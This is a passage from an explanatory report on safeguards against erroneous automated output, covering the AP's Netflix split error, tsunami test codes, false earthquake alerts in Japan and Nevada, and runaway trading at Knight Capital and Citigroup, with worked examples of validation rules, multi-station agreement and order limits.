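To prevent this, the software stores each number with its unit and does not compare numbers with different units. For a company's results, the unit includes the currency, the period and the share basis. The software also needs a list of coming splits. Netflix (2015) had announced its split three weeks earlier, including the date when trading at the new price would start. Even without the list, the company's results suggested a split, because $26.3 million of profit at 6 cents a share implies about 438 million shares, roughly seven times as many as before.

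An operator could do this check simply by holding every earnings story about a company that has split its shares since its last results, which would delay few stories. But the list of splits has to arrive in time. Under the current timetable for Nasdaq's feed, exchanges submit splits and similar changes by 8:55 p.m. and the next session starts at about 4 a.m., which leaves about seven hours to load them. The longer sessions cut that to about 40 minutes.

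Business Insider thought any thinking human would have avoided the AP's mistake. But the AP also had to correct Liedtke's human-written story about the results, which wrongly said the split had happened the previous week (*Correction*).

The AP's Lou Ferrara said in the Tow Center's *Potentials* that automation had cut the error rate in earnings stories from about 7% to about 1%, and that the remaining errors came from the source data. He gave Fusion a figure of 3,700 stories a quarter, so a 1% error rate would mean about 37 wrong stories each quarter. If he was right about where the errors came from, better checks on incoming data are the obvious way to reduce them.

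### Possible values

The best limits are ones that no correct value can break. In November 2026, unofficial results in Wyandot County, Ohio, showed more votes in some races than ballots cast because someone had left mock results in the totals, according to Lead Stories' *WRONG Wyandot County, Ohio, Unofficial Results Show More Votes Than Ballots* (2026). Each voter has one vote in a race for a single seat, so software that compared votes with ballots would have caught the error without ever rejecting a correct count.

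Most limits are less clear-cut. Netflix's share price fell 86% overnight, from around $700 to around $98. A rule that holds any story or price implying a one-day change of more than 50% would have stopped both the AP's story and the false Amazon price, but it would also hold news of a genuine collapse.

Range checks miss small errors, including some that change the meaning of a story. In July 2026 the Associated Press (2026), still using software from the same company, reported that Netflix had earned 80 cents a share against a forecast of 79. If the earnings figure in the data had been two cents too low, the story would have said Netflix missed the forecast, and no sensible range check would have flagged the error.

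### Fit with other information

The three false California earthquakes of May 2015 had magnitudes between 4.8 and 5.5, which are possible there. Quakebot produced stories about all three, and the Times published them. The Tow Center noted that a simple comparison with Twitter activity would have exposed the false alarms. At the time, the US Geological Survey was publishing a count of tweets per minute containing the word "earthquake" in several languages. The count was zero for the false alarms and 56 for the real earthquake off Japan that had triggered one of them.

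Researchers at the Survey had found that tweets could locate an earthquake within 20 seconds to two minutes of its start. Delaying a news story that long would do little harm, but the same delay would make an earthquake warning useless. Requiring tweets as confirmation would also reject real earthquakes in places where few people post. The check should count only posts that appeared before the official alert, to exclude automated repeats of it.

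Sometimes an error shows only when prices in the same feed are compared. WatersTechnology's *Data Error Hits Nasdaq Tech Stocks on Key Finance Websites* counted 24 affected securities in the Nasdaq incident. If a dozen unrelated companies suddenly trade at the same price to the cent, something is wrong with the feed, even if each price is plausible on its own. Software can detect this by collecting prices for about a second before releasing any of them.

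### A rule set for tsunami messages

Suppose a pipeline receives a tsunami message with this code, adapted from the sample in the Weather Service's 2018 notice:

`/T.NEW.PAAQ.TS.W.9013.260217T1730Z-000000T0000Z/`

The T means test. NEW marks the first message about an event, PAAQ is the tsunami centre in Alaska, and TS.W stands for tsunami warning. The event number is 9013, and the event starts at 17:30 Coordinated Universal Time on 17 February 2026, with no end time given.

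The pipeline releases a message only if the start time is within 30 minutes of the current time, the first letter is O, the event number is below 9000, and the closing marker is present. If a message meets these conditions but has "TEST" in its heading, the pipeline holds it for a person to check. The five invented messages below all arrive at 17:31 that day.

| Message | First letter | Event number | "TEST" in heading | Closing marker | Result |
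|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly coded test | T | 9013 | Yes | Yes | Rejected |
| Test cut off before its code | Missing | Missing | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Test coded as live | O | 0013 | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Drill sent as a real warning by mistake | O | 0013 | No | Yes | Released |
| Real warning | O | 0013 | No | Yes | Released |

A simpler rule that rejected messages with a T and released everything else would have let the second and third messages through. It might also have released a real test message. The National Weather Service's *WEXX20 PAAQ* (2026), an archived copy of a test from that day, has its heading directly after the message's identifier, where the 2018 notice places the code. A program looking for a T there would have found none.

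The drill still gets through because its fields match those of the real warning. To stop it, the pipeline would have to check data outside the message, such as whether there had been a large earthquake in the past hour. But volcanic eruptions can also cause tsunamis, as one near Tonga did in January 2022, and a rule that required an earthquake would have blocked the alerts that followed.

### True warnings that look false

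AccuWeather argued that treating the contradictory message as a test would have put lives at risk if the tsunami had been real. The strength of that argument depends on how often such a message is real. The Weather Service runs monthly tests for the East and Gulf coasts. If those coasts also get one real warning every 20 years, and tests and real warnings are equally likely to arrive with contradictory codes, there would be 240 contradictory tests for every contradictory real warning. Releasing such a message would then be right only if missing a real warning did more than 240 times the harm of a false alarm.

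A tsunami on a crowded coast could easily do that much harm. But AccuWeather's app is only one of several warning channels, so a missed alert there would hurt only people who got no other warning. The default is defensible, though AccuWeather could have made it much less harmful. The company said that users who opened the alert saw that the message was a test, and the notification could have included the word "test".

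Genuine messages also contain mistakes. The Weather Service dated its 2018 notice about test codes "Thu Oct 3 2018", but 3 October was a Wednesday, and the header gives the 4th. A strict check for consistent dates would have rejected the notice.

A tighter limit may not help with extreme values. The false alert for Tokyo in August 2016 gave a magnitude of 9.1, about the size of the earthquake that devastated northeastern Japan in 2011. Any magnitude limit that blocked the false alert would also have blocked a correct report of the 2011 earthquake.

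The usual way of counting errors, across all notices, hides wrong rejections of rare, serious events. Suppose a feed carries 10,000 earthquake notices a year, including one true report of a magnitude 8.6 and four false ones. A rule that rejects everything above 8.5 makes only one wrong rejection in 10,000 notices, but it blocks the report of the only real earthquake of that size. Operators should therefore measure false rejections separately for rare, serious events.

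A system can also have two limits, one for impossible values and one for unusual ones. It rejects the impossible values and holds the unusual ones for a short, fixed time while a person or another source confirms them. If no answer comes by the deadline, the system should probably send a tsunami warning but can keep holding a bankruptcy headline.

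## Requiring several sources to agree before an alert goes out

An earthquake warning has to arrive before the shaking, so confirmation must come within seconds, and only other seismometers are fast enough to provide it. Japan's system warns the public only if at least two stations have detected an earthquake. This requirement works well against a fault in one instrument, but much less well against a fault shared by several stations or an error in the program that processes all their data.

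### How an earthquake warning works

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of wave. P waves do little damage and travel at about 7 kilometres a second, while S waves cause most of the strong shaking and travel at about 4, according to *緊急地震速報とは*, a guide to Japan's earthquake warning system. A station near the epicentre records the P waves and signals a processing centre almost instantly, so people farther away can get a warning before the S waves reach them. Japan's system draws on about 690 stations run by the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) and about 970 run by a national research institute, some of them on the seabed.

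The Japan Meteorological Agency's earthquake early warning software used to start by grouping detections by earthquake. On 5 January 2018 it wrongly combined the detections from two simultaneous earthquakes, one in Toyama and one off Ibaraki on the other side of the country, and predicted far too much shaking. The agency has since replaced its several methods of locating earthquakes with a single one that doesn't need a separate grouping step, according to its *緊急地震速報の技術的改善(令和５年)* (2023).

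Next the software estimates the earthquake's location from when the waves reached each station. It estimates the magnitude from the size of the waves, corrected for distance, so an error in the location can cause an error in the magnitude. In June 2024 a magnitude 6.0 earthquake struck the Noto peninsula, but the software located it in Toyama Bay and too deep. It therefore calculated that the P waves would last longer than they did, measured the larger S waves as if they were P waves, and estimated a magnitude of 7.4. People across much of Honshu, Japan's main island, received a needless warning, according to Noguchi's *2024年の緊急地震速報の発表状況*.

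The software uses the location and magnitude to predict how strongly each area will shake. Japan's intensity scale runs from 0 to 7, with 5 and 6 each split into a lower and an upper step. A prediction of lower 5 or more normally triggers a public warning. Since 2018 the system has also used a second method, which predicts shaking from what nearby stations have measured and needs no estimate of magnitude.

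The software repeats these steps as more data arrives. The JMA's log of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off northeastern Japan in April 2026 shows a first estimate of 4.7 about five seconds after detection. The estimate had reached 6.2 after 11 seconds. A large fault takes many seconds to break, so estimates from its first waves are too low. The public warning went out 19.8 seconds after detection.

### Why no person can approve a warning

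On 28 July 2026 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck Kumamoto, in southern Japan, and produced shaking of intensity 7. The JMA's *緊急地震速報の内容* (2026), a log of the warning, records that the first station detected the earthquake 2.9 seconds after it began. The public warning went out 3.8 seconds after that detection.

By then 6.7 seconds had passed, and the S waves had travelled about 27 kilometres. Because the earthquake was 16 kilometres deep, the waves had reached everyone within about 21 kilometres of the epicentre. If a person had taken ten seconds to approve the warning, that radius would have grown to about 65 kilometres, and the area without a warning would have been nine times as large.

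Waiting even two more seconds for another station would have doubled the area that got no warning. The people in that area are closest to the epicentre, where the shaking is usually worst.

A reviewer might well have rejected this warning too. When it went out, the magnitude in the log was 1.0. That was probably a placeholder, and the warning probably came from the second method, but a person with a few seconds to decide would have seen a severe warning for an earthquake too small to feel.

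### The false alert in Nevada

On 4 December 2025 ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached phones through the federal alert system, the MyShake app and the phones' own operating systems. Some recipients were hundreds of miles away in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a letter from five members of Congress to the US Geological Survey (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025).

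The software had misread data from five stations near the California border as an earthquake. USGS traced three of the false readings to faulty communications between Reno and the ShakeAlert processing centres. The seismometer at a fourth station had malfunctioned. The fifth station, in a built-up area, had picked up local noise, which is common at such stations but rarely strong enough to matter.

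Counting each station as a separate source made the evidence look stronger than it was. Three of the five readings apparently had a single origin, so the software had closer to three independent sources than five, and all three were wrong.

### The arithmetic of a shared link

Suppose, for illustration, that an area has five stations, and each has a 0.001 chance of falsely signalling an earthquake in any ten-second period. If the stations are independent, the chance that four particular stations all do so in the same period is 0.001⁴, or 1 in 10¹². There are five ways to choose the four, so the chance that at least four falsely agree is about 5 in 10¹².

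Now suppose three of the stations share a communications link that has a 0.0001 chance of making all three signal falsely. If that happens, four stations will falsely agree if just one of the other two is also wrong, which has a chance of about 0.002. The combined chance is 0.0001 × 0.002, or 2 in 10⁷, about 40,000 times the first figure. A year has about 3.2 million ten-second periods, so the rate of false alerts would rise from one in about 60,000 years to one about every 19 months.

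The table shows what happens if the operator requires more or fewer stations to agree. In the last column, each station is assumed to have an independent 5% chance of failing to report a real earthquake.

| Stations that must agree | False agreement, all independent | False agreement, three sharing a link | Too few stations report a real earthquake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 9,000 | 0.003% |
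| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 5 in 10¹² | 2 in 10⁷ | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10¹⁰ | 23% |

When stations share a link, requiring three to agree is hardly better than requiring two, because a single fault can produce false detections from all three. Requiring all five to agree nearly eliminates false alerts, but the system would miss almost a quarter of real earthquakes, or at least have to wait for more distant stations.

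The example probably underestimates how often the two stations outside the link are wrong. On these numbers, a link failure is about 2,000 times as likely to coincide with an error at just one of them as with errors at both, yet in Nevada both were wrong. That could be bad luck, but noise is common in towns, and a broken instrument stays broken until someone repairs it. If one of the two is already sending false signals, a link failure alone is enough to trigger an alert, and the chance of a false alert rises to 1 in 10,000.

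An operator should stop counting a station toward the required agreement as soon as it knows the station is faulty. The Japan Meteorological Agency did this in August 2025, when two seabed stations made a magnitude 4.6 earthquake look like a 6.4. It stopped using both stations the same day and brought them back a week later.

The links to those two stations were working. The JMA's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025) explains that both stations had recorded values outside a preset range, so the software repeated the last acceptable value for several seconds. It then integrated the acceleration twice to calculate how far the ground had moved. An acceleration held constant at *a* for *t* seconds gives a movement of ½*at*², so one centimetre per second squared held for five seconds becomes 12.5 centimetres, unless the software filters it out. A rule meant to suppress bad data therefore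 produced the same large error at both stations at once. The errors briefly raised the predicted intensity to 4, which was too low for a public warning, and the agency corrected the range.

### Counting paths and silent stations

One remedy is to count communication paths as well as stations. In the example, the operator could require four stations on at least three separate paths. The link and both of the other stations would then have to fail together to cause a false alert, a chance of about 1 in 10¹⁰. This rule is less likely to miss a real earthquake than one requiring all five stations, because an alert can still go out when one of the three linked stations is offline.

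An operator that requires several stations to agree before an alert goes out needs a record of each station's power supply, clock, relay equipment, software version and other dependencies, so that it can tell which stations could fail together. In August 2013 a fault at one relay station put wrong times on data from seabed seismometers, and the Japan Meteorological Agency's software processed the resulting noise as strong shaking.

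But the rule would probably not have stopped the Nevada alert, assuming the fourth and fifth stations used separate paths. The software could also have checked whether nearby stations had detected nothing. A real magnitude 5.9 earthquake would have shaken every working station in the area, while faults at a few stations would not have produced readings at the others.

This check takes time because the software can count a station as silent only after the waves should have reached it. P waves need about five seconds to reach a station 35 kilometres farther out. Where stations are close together, the software can finish the check before sending an alert, and elsewhere it can at least use the check to cancel a false alert. It also has to distinguish a station that detects no shaking from one that has lost its connection, or an outage during a real earthquake would look like evidence that there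 was no earthquake.

USGS said it was changing how its software recognises false signals while keeping its alerts extremely fast. It did not say whether it would count paths or silent stations.

### Japan's magnitude 9.9 alert

Japan issued a false earthquake alert on 16 October 2026 even though its instruments were working. At about 12:38 p.m., a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck near Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula at a depth of 160 kilometres. The Japan Meteorological Agency estimated the magnitude at 9.9 and, two minutes after the earthquake, warned people from Hokkaido to central Japan of shaking up to intensity 7. The strongest shaking in Japan was intensity 1, in the city of Hakodate, according to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026).

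CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026) reports that the alert sounded on millions of phones. An automatic safety system stopped bullet trains on the Tokaido line between Shin-Yokohama and Toyohashi, and they started again at about 1 p.m., according to FNN Prime Online's *「びっくりした」緊急地震速報取り消しで各地混乱* (2026). The JMA cancelled the warning at 12:48 and said it had never cancelled a public warning before.

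An earthquake three units of magnitude larger produces waves 1,000 times as large and releases about 32,000 times as much energy. In its second statement that day, the JMA blamed the software for applying a formula meant for earthquakes in and around Japan to a very distant one, and for using one epicentre to calculate the magnitude and another to predict the shaking, according to TECH+'s *気象厅、取り消した緊急地震速報(警報)の理由を第2報で説明* (2026).

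The second error matters because shaking weakens with distance. Even when the software badly exaggerates an earthquake's magnitude, it predicts weaker shaking if it places the epicentre far away. Here it combined the exaggerated magnitude with an epicentre in the Kuril Islands, which run from Kamchatka down to Hokkaido.

In July 2020, the Japan Meteorological Agency's system sent Tokyo a false alarm after misplacing a magnitude 5.8 earthquake by about 450 kilometres and estimating its magnitude at 7.3, BloombergQuint reported in *‘Overstated Magnitude’ Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge*. A station more than 800 kilometres away had inflated the estimate, so the agency stopped using stations over 700 kilometres from the epicentre to calculate magnitude.

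On the night of the 2026 alert, the JMA announced that this rule had not been working. It had restored the rule at about 9:30 p.m. and confirmed that the same earthquake would no longer trigger a warning, according to Akinai's (2026) *ドコモ端末に緊急地震速報が届かず 総務相「他社にも必要な対応を促す」*.

By 17 November the Japan Meteorological Agency had fixed both malfunctions behind its false M9.9 earthquake alert. A programming defect had let the software use two different epicentres, and a human error during a system update had let distant data back into the magnitude calculation, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert* (2026).

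The agency had a similar failure in 2009, when a contractor changed the warning software without telling it and made a programming error that caused a false public warning. In *緊急地震速報に係る誤報の再発防止策等について* (2009), the JMA promised to test the whole system after any change, not just the part that had changed. Such a test would have exposed the 2026 fault only if it included an earthquake that the distance rule was supposed to handle. The recordings from July 2020 were an obvious choice. Operators should repeat such tests after every update, because a safeguard that is rarely triggered can be off for years without anyone noticing.

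### When the stations are right and the software is wrong

Requiring more stations to agree would not have prevented the October alert, because many of them had correctly recorded waves from a real earthquake. The error occurred after the software had combined their data. Agreement between sources protects only against faults that arise before their data is combined.

Repeating the calculation did not help either. In *【速報】マグニチュード9.9（M9.9）緊急地震速報*, the technology blogger Akiyama (2026) published screenshots from a public map of live seismometer readings. They show that the 36th update, more than six minutes after the alert, still gave magnitude 9.9. The updates came from the same program and had the same faults, so they added almost no information to the first estimate.

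A separately written program might have given a different result. Japan's second prediction method is a partial example, since it measures shaking directly and would have detected almost none. But the Kumamoto warning suggests that the system alerts the public when either method predicts strong shaking. Under such a rule, the second method can add a warning that the first missed, but it can't stop a false one.

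Checking whether the magnitude was plausible would have helped more. The largest recorded earthquake, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. A rushed estimate of a real giant earthquake might exceed that, so the software could set aside any estimate above 9.5 and rely on the second method until the two agree.

Software could probably also have cancelled the false alarm sooner by comparing the predicted wave with readings from the stations it should have reached. One of Akiyama's screenshots, from 12:41:51, shows the predicted wave reaching northeastern Honshu while the stations it had supposedly passed stayed quiet. The JMA cancelled the warning about six minutes later, once it was clear that waves had arrived without strong shaking. Japan already runs a similar check on the preliminary forecasts it issues from a single station, and cancels them within seconds if no second station detects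 the earthquake.

### Why Docomo's customers heard nothing

Customers of NTT Docomo, one of the five mobile networks that carry these warnings, did not get the alert. Akinai reports that Docomo told the government the data had arrived in a partly different format than before and its system could not process it normally. The company said it had never failed to deliver a warning before. Keitai Watch's *ドコモ、16日地震の「緊急地震速報」不配の原因を解消* (2026) reports that Docomo finished the repair at 7:04 p.m. the next day.

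The minister's account did not explain what was different about the data. If the JMA's malfunction had produced the odd format, Docomo might still have delivered a true warning. But if the format appears only for exceptionally large earthquakes, the network would have failed when a real one struck. Operators can test for the second possibility by sending every permitted value through the delivery system, including values that have never occurred.

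The warning also went out over other mobile networks and municipal loudspeakers, so many Docomo customers probably heard it anyway. Sending an alert through several channels reduces missed alerts because any one channel is enough, whereas requiring several detectors to agree reduces false alerts. Channels, like detectors, can share faults. If all five networks had used Docomo's software, none of their customers' phones would have sounded.

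### Missed alerts and false alarms

In Japan, ordinary prediction errors overstate earthquake shaking about as often as they understate it. The JMA's *緊急地震速報の提供状況* (2026) lists each month's public warnings and any earthquakes that should have had one. In December 2025 and in April, June, July and August 2026, the agency issued 16 warnings. For three of them, the shaking stayed below intensity lower 5 everywhere. The agency issued no warning for three other earthquakes that reached lower 5, having predicted intensity 4 for each.

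If the agency had warned the public at a predicted 4, it would have caught all three, but it would also have sent warnings for every other earthquake with that prediction. The system issued 523 forecasts in those months, most of which never became public warnings. Sending even a small fraction of those to the public would have multiplied the number of alarms.

How much that would matter depends on how people respond to false alarms, which reports from the day of an incident can't show. FNN Prime Online quoted someone on the coast who had expected shaking and was a little startled when none came. Mullin and colleagues wrote that the Nevada alert "understandably caused confusion among emergency managers and the public." Both reactions suggest that people took the alerts seriously, but an operator can't tell from them whether the same people will take cover next time.

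An operator would need to find the actual values for the figures in this invented example. A real warning reaches a million people, and 600,000 take cover. If the warning is missed, all 600,000 lose that protection. A false alarm lowers the number who would respond to 550,000 for a year, and the chance of a damaging earthquake in that year is one in ten. The expected loss from a false alarm is then 5,000 people's protection, so one missed warning does as much harm as 120 false alarms, not counting stopped trains and people who hurt themselves rushing for cover.

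False alarms do more harm if they lead people to turn off their alerts for good. If 100,000 of the 600,000 did so after one false alarm, they would be unprotected in the next earthquake, whenever it came, and six false alarms would do as much harm as one missed warning. An operator should therefore track how many people disable alerts after a false alarm, and survey whether people took cover at the next real one. Complaints are a poor substitute for this data because a false alarm produces thousands of them within minutes, while a missed earthquake of moderate strength may produce only a line in a monthly table. An agency that responds mainly to complaints will probably set its system to send too few alerts.

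Different users can also have different thresholds. Stopping for a false alert delays a railway by perhaps 20 minutes, but a train that doesn't stop for a real earthquake may derail, so it makes sense for the railway to act on weaker evidence than a public warning requires. Japan partly works this way. Besides public warnings, the JMA issues forecasts at a much lower threshold, including for earthquakes with a predicted intensity of 3, according to its *令和５年４月から令和６年３月までに発表した緊急地震速報の検証* (2024). Noguchi reports that in 2024 the JMA issued forecasts for 1,215 earthquakes and warned the general public about 33 of them.

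## Limiting what a trading system can send

On the morning of 1 August 2012, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm lost over $460 million. Better checks on incoming data would not have helped, because the customers' orders were correct and the fault was in the last program they passed through on their way to the exchanges. Knight needed a limit on that program's output but didn't have one.

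The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

Knight carried out about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS program split each customer's order, known as the parent order, into smaller child orders and sent those to the exchanges as shares became available. SMARS ran on eight servers.

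Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, which was due to open on 1 August. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order that had once switched the old function on. This was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server.

Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. A counter originally added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped Power Peg once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could still run but would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

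Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed the eighth server. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure called for a check. The staged installation, normally a good precaution, probably revealed very little, because orders that used the flag would not have arrived until the programme opened.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. On average, each of the 212 parent orders led to about 19,000 trades. After 45 minutes, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors also traded at distorted prices.

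### Why the existing safeguards failed

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and the people who received them generally didn't read them as they came in. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault. If one person had been responsible for reading error messages on the morning of a launch, 89 minutes would probably have been long enough to find the missed server.

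SMARS also had a price cap, which stopped a parent order's limit price from being more than 9.5% worse than the best market price when the order arrived. The cap did not apply to orders received before the market opened and intended for the day's first auction, and all 212 were such orders. Even if the cap had covered them, it would have done little, because it checked an order's price but not how many shares SMARS had already traded.

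The surplus trades went into an internal account that held any trade the software could not match to an unfilled order. The account had a $2 million limit, which the position passed in less than a second if it grew at an even pace. But Knight had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders, so exceeding it did not stop them. The account also mixed positions from several sources, and staff couldn't quickly tell where each position had come from.

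At the market opening, senior staff saw on a monitor called PMON that the position was growing. PMON raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to memorize them. In heavy trading it also fell behind and showed inaccurate figures. Staff still noticed the problem quickly, but they spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market.

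During that search, Knight's staff made the fault worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders were still arriving with the reused flag, so those servers began to run Power Peg too. Going back to the previous version, usually a sensible response to a bad update, was unsafe here because the incoming orders had changed along with the code. The SEC found that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

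### Comparing shares sent with shares requested

The SEC gave a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it as an example of a control that Knight lacked. It can be written as a short rule:

Before the router sends a child order, the trading system should add the order's shares to those already traded and those still open for the same parent order. If the total exceeds the size of the parent order, the system should block the child order and halt the router.

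If a customer asks for 1,000 shares and SMARS sends child orders for 100 at a time, the rule blocks the eleventh order after ten have filled, because it would bring the total to 1,100. With this rule, Knight would have bought only what its customers had requested.

The check must count child orders still waiting at an exchange, because they may all fill. Knight's position limits for its trading groups left such orders out. The check must also keep its own tally from the exchanges' reports of completed trades, because a check that relied on Power Peg's counter would have failed when the counter did. Knight already had the necessary information. Another part of its order system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS.

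The rule can halt a router that is working correctly. Routers often replace a child order by cancelling it and sending another, and if the new order goes out before the exchange confirms the cancellation, the total is briefly too high. An operator could block every surplus order but halt the router only after, say, five blocks within a second. Power Peg was producing nearly 1,500 trades a second, so this allowance would have added almost nothing to Knight's losses.

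A limit on the firm's total position is a useful second safeguard. Knight's purchases and short sales came to $6.65 billion, and it lost about 7% of that. If its software had stopped sending orders at $500 million, which it would have reached in three to four minutes at an even pace, a 7% loss would have been $35 million. The loss would probably have been even smaller, because Knight's own trading was pushing prices against it. A position limit also doesn't depend on linking child orders to parent orders, so it works even when the check that compares them is broken.

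### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

US law already required such limits by 2012. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar private trading venue, including brokers that let their customers use that access.

The rule requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to block orders before they enter the market if they would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a credit or capital limit set in advance. The controls must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because the price or size is outside set bounds or the order looks like a duplicate. The bounds must apply to single orders or to all orders sent over a short period. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once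 a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

The controls have to act before an order leaves, so a monitor like PMON, which showed positions after the trades had happened, could not satisfy the rule however closely people watched it. Knight had checks in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for filling orders internally, but all of them came before SMARS. The SEC found that Knight also needed a check immediately before orders went to the market, to catch errors that arose after the earlier checks.

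Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, and the risk of such a loss had already given Knight a strong reason to want a working limit.

Under the rule, each broker chooses its own thresholds and must be able to defend them as appropriate. A broker could therefore set a limit so high that it hardly ever stops anything.

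### The October 2011 loss and the compliance reviews

Knight had a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011, it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems using made-up data. When trading began on Monday, one of its market-making desks was still using that data to generate live price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight responded by confining the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. These were reasonable repairs, and the second was the kind of automatic stop that SMARS lacked. But Knight did not ask whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons. The SEC concluded that Knight had reacted "narrowly", with changes meant only to prevent the same problem from recurring.

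A broader question might have been whether any system at the firm could keep trading after something had gone wrong, as SMARS could. The firm evidently knew how to build automatic stops, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

Knight's compliance reviews also missed the gap. The first, in 2011, mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. PMON would have passed a check against its own specification because it displayed positions as intended. Later reviews followed written procedures, but some staff thought these required them to evaluate the controls, while others thought they only had to confirm that controls existed.

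The list left out the lead market-making desk until July 2012, although that desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that Knight's controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates with a similar mistake. All of them believed that Knight was compliant, so correcting the wording would not have revealed the problem.

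### Citigroup's $444 billion order

The comparison that would have saved Knight does not help if the parent order itself is wrong. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. One unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of Britain's financial markets.

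Citigroup's system had two kinds of limit. A hard block cancels an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block displays a warning that the trader can dismiss. This is what became of the order:

| Stage | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Order as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected for missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
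| Suspended by other limits after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks removed more than half of the order by value but only a sixth of the stocks. They applied to each stock separately, with a limit of $2 billion or 200 million shares. The order averaged about $1.3 billion per stock, so most stocks were under the limit. Citigroup later lowered the dollar limit to $250 million, but an order for 349 stocks could still in theory total $87 billion. An order made up of many parts needs a limit on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but the bank had not extended it to London.

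Soft blocks did warn the trader. A single window listed 711 messages, with 18 visible at a time, and had a button to override every soft warning at once. The trader pressed it without scrolling through the list. Another window then showed the total still to be sold, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

The trader had checked the size of the order, but the field showing it was wrong. A price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price of the index, and the field showed −58,000,000 where the trader expected 58 million. The missing feed also weakened a soft block on orders above $100 million in total, and the only warning displayed was that the total could not be found. This was a common-cause failure, because one fault affected both safeguards. A limit that cannot calculate the value it checks should block the order, or at least use the previous day's price.

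The trading algorithm did the most to limit the damage, because it spread its sales over the day in proportion to normal trading volumes. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of what it had received, but that was still 24 times what the trader had intended to sell. A European share index fell by about 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

Two teams were supposed to be monitoring orders. One was covering for colleagues on leave and received 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds. It did not pass them on, and spent the next few minutes phoning other desks and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. The other team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and the team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the order had been cancelled. The trader discovered the error at 9:07 while checking that a junior colleague had booked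 a different trade correctly, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of British banks and large investment firms. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million.

Eleven days after the incident, London had a hard block on the total, at $4 billion. This would have cancelled the whole $444 billion order, but it would not stop a smaller mistake. If the trader had used the right field but added a zero, the order would have been for $580 million, which is under the new limit, and only a soft block would have applied. Lowering the hard block far enough to catch that error would also stop genuine trades, since the client's trade that morning was worth about $1.1 billion. Operators therefore need warnings that people read as well as limits that they cannot override.

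Citigroup had reason to doubt that its traders read soft-block warnings. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders in the region overrode soft blocks. People also get used to dismissing a warning that is usually wrong. That November, a trader dismissed one that turned out to be real, and explained that traders often saw it because of problems with market data.

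### A limit that another change switched off

An earlier failure at Citigroup was much closer to Knight's. In May 2021 one of its systems sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single client's trade. The exchange, rather than Citigroup, noticed the problem at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup stopped the orders by 2:45. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders, which would take about half an hour at that rate, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes before anyone noticed.

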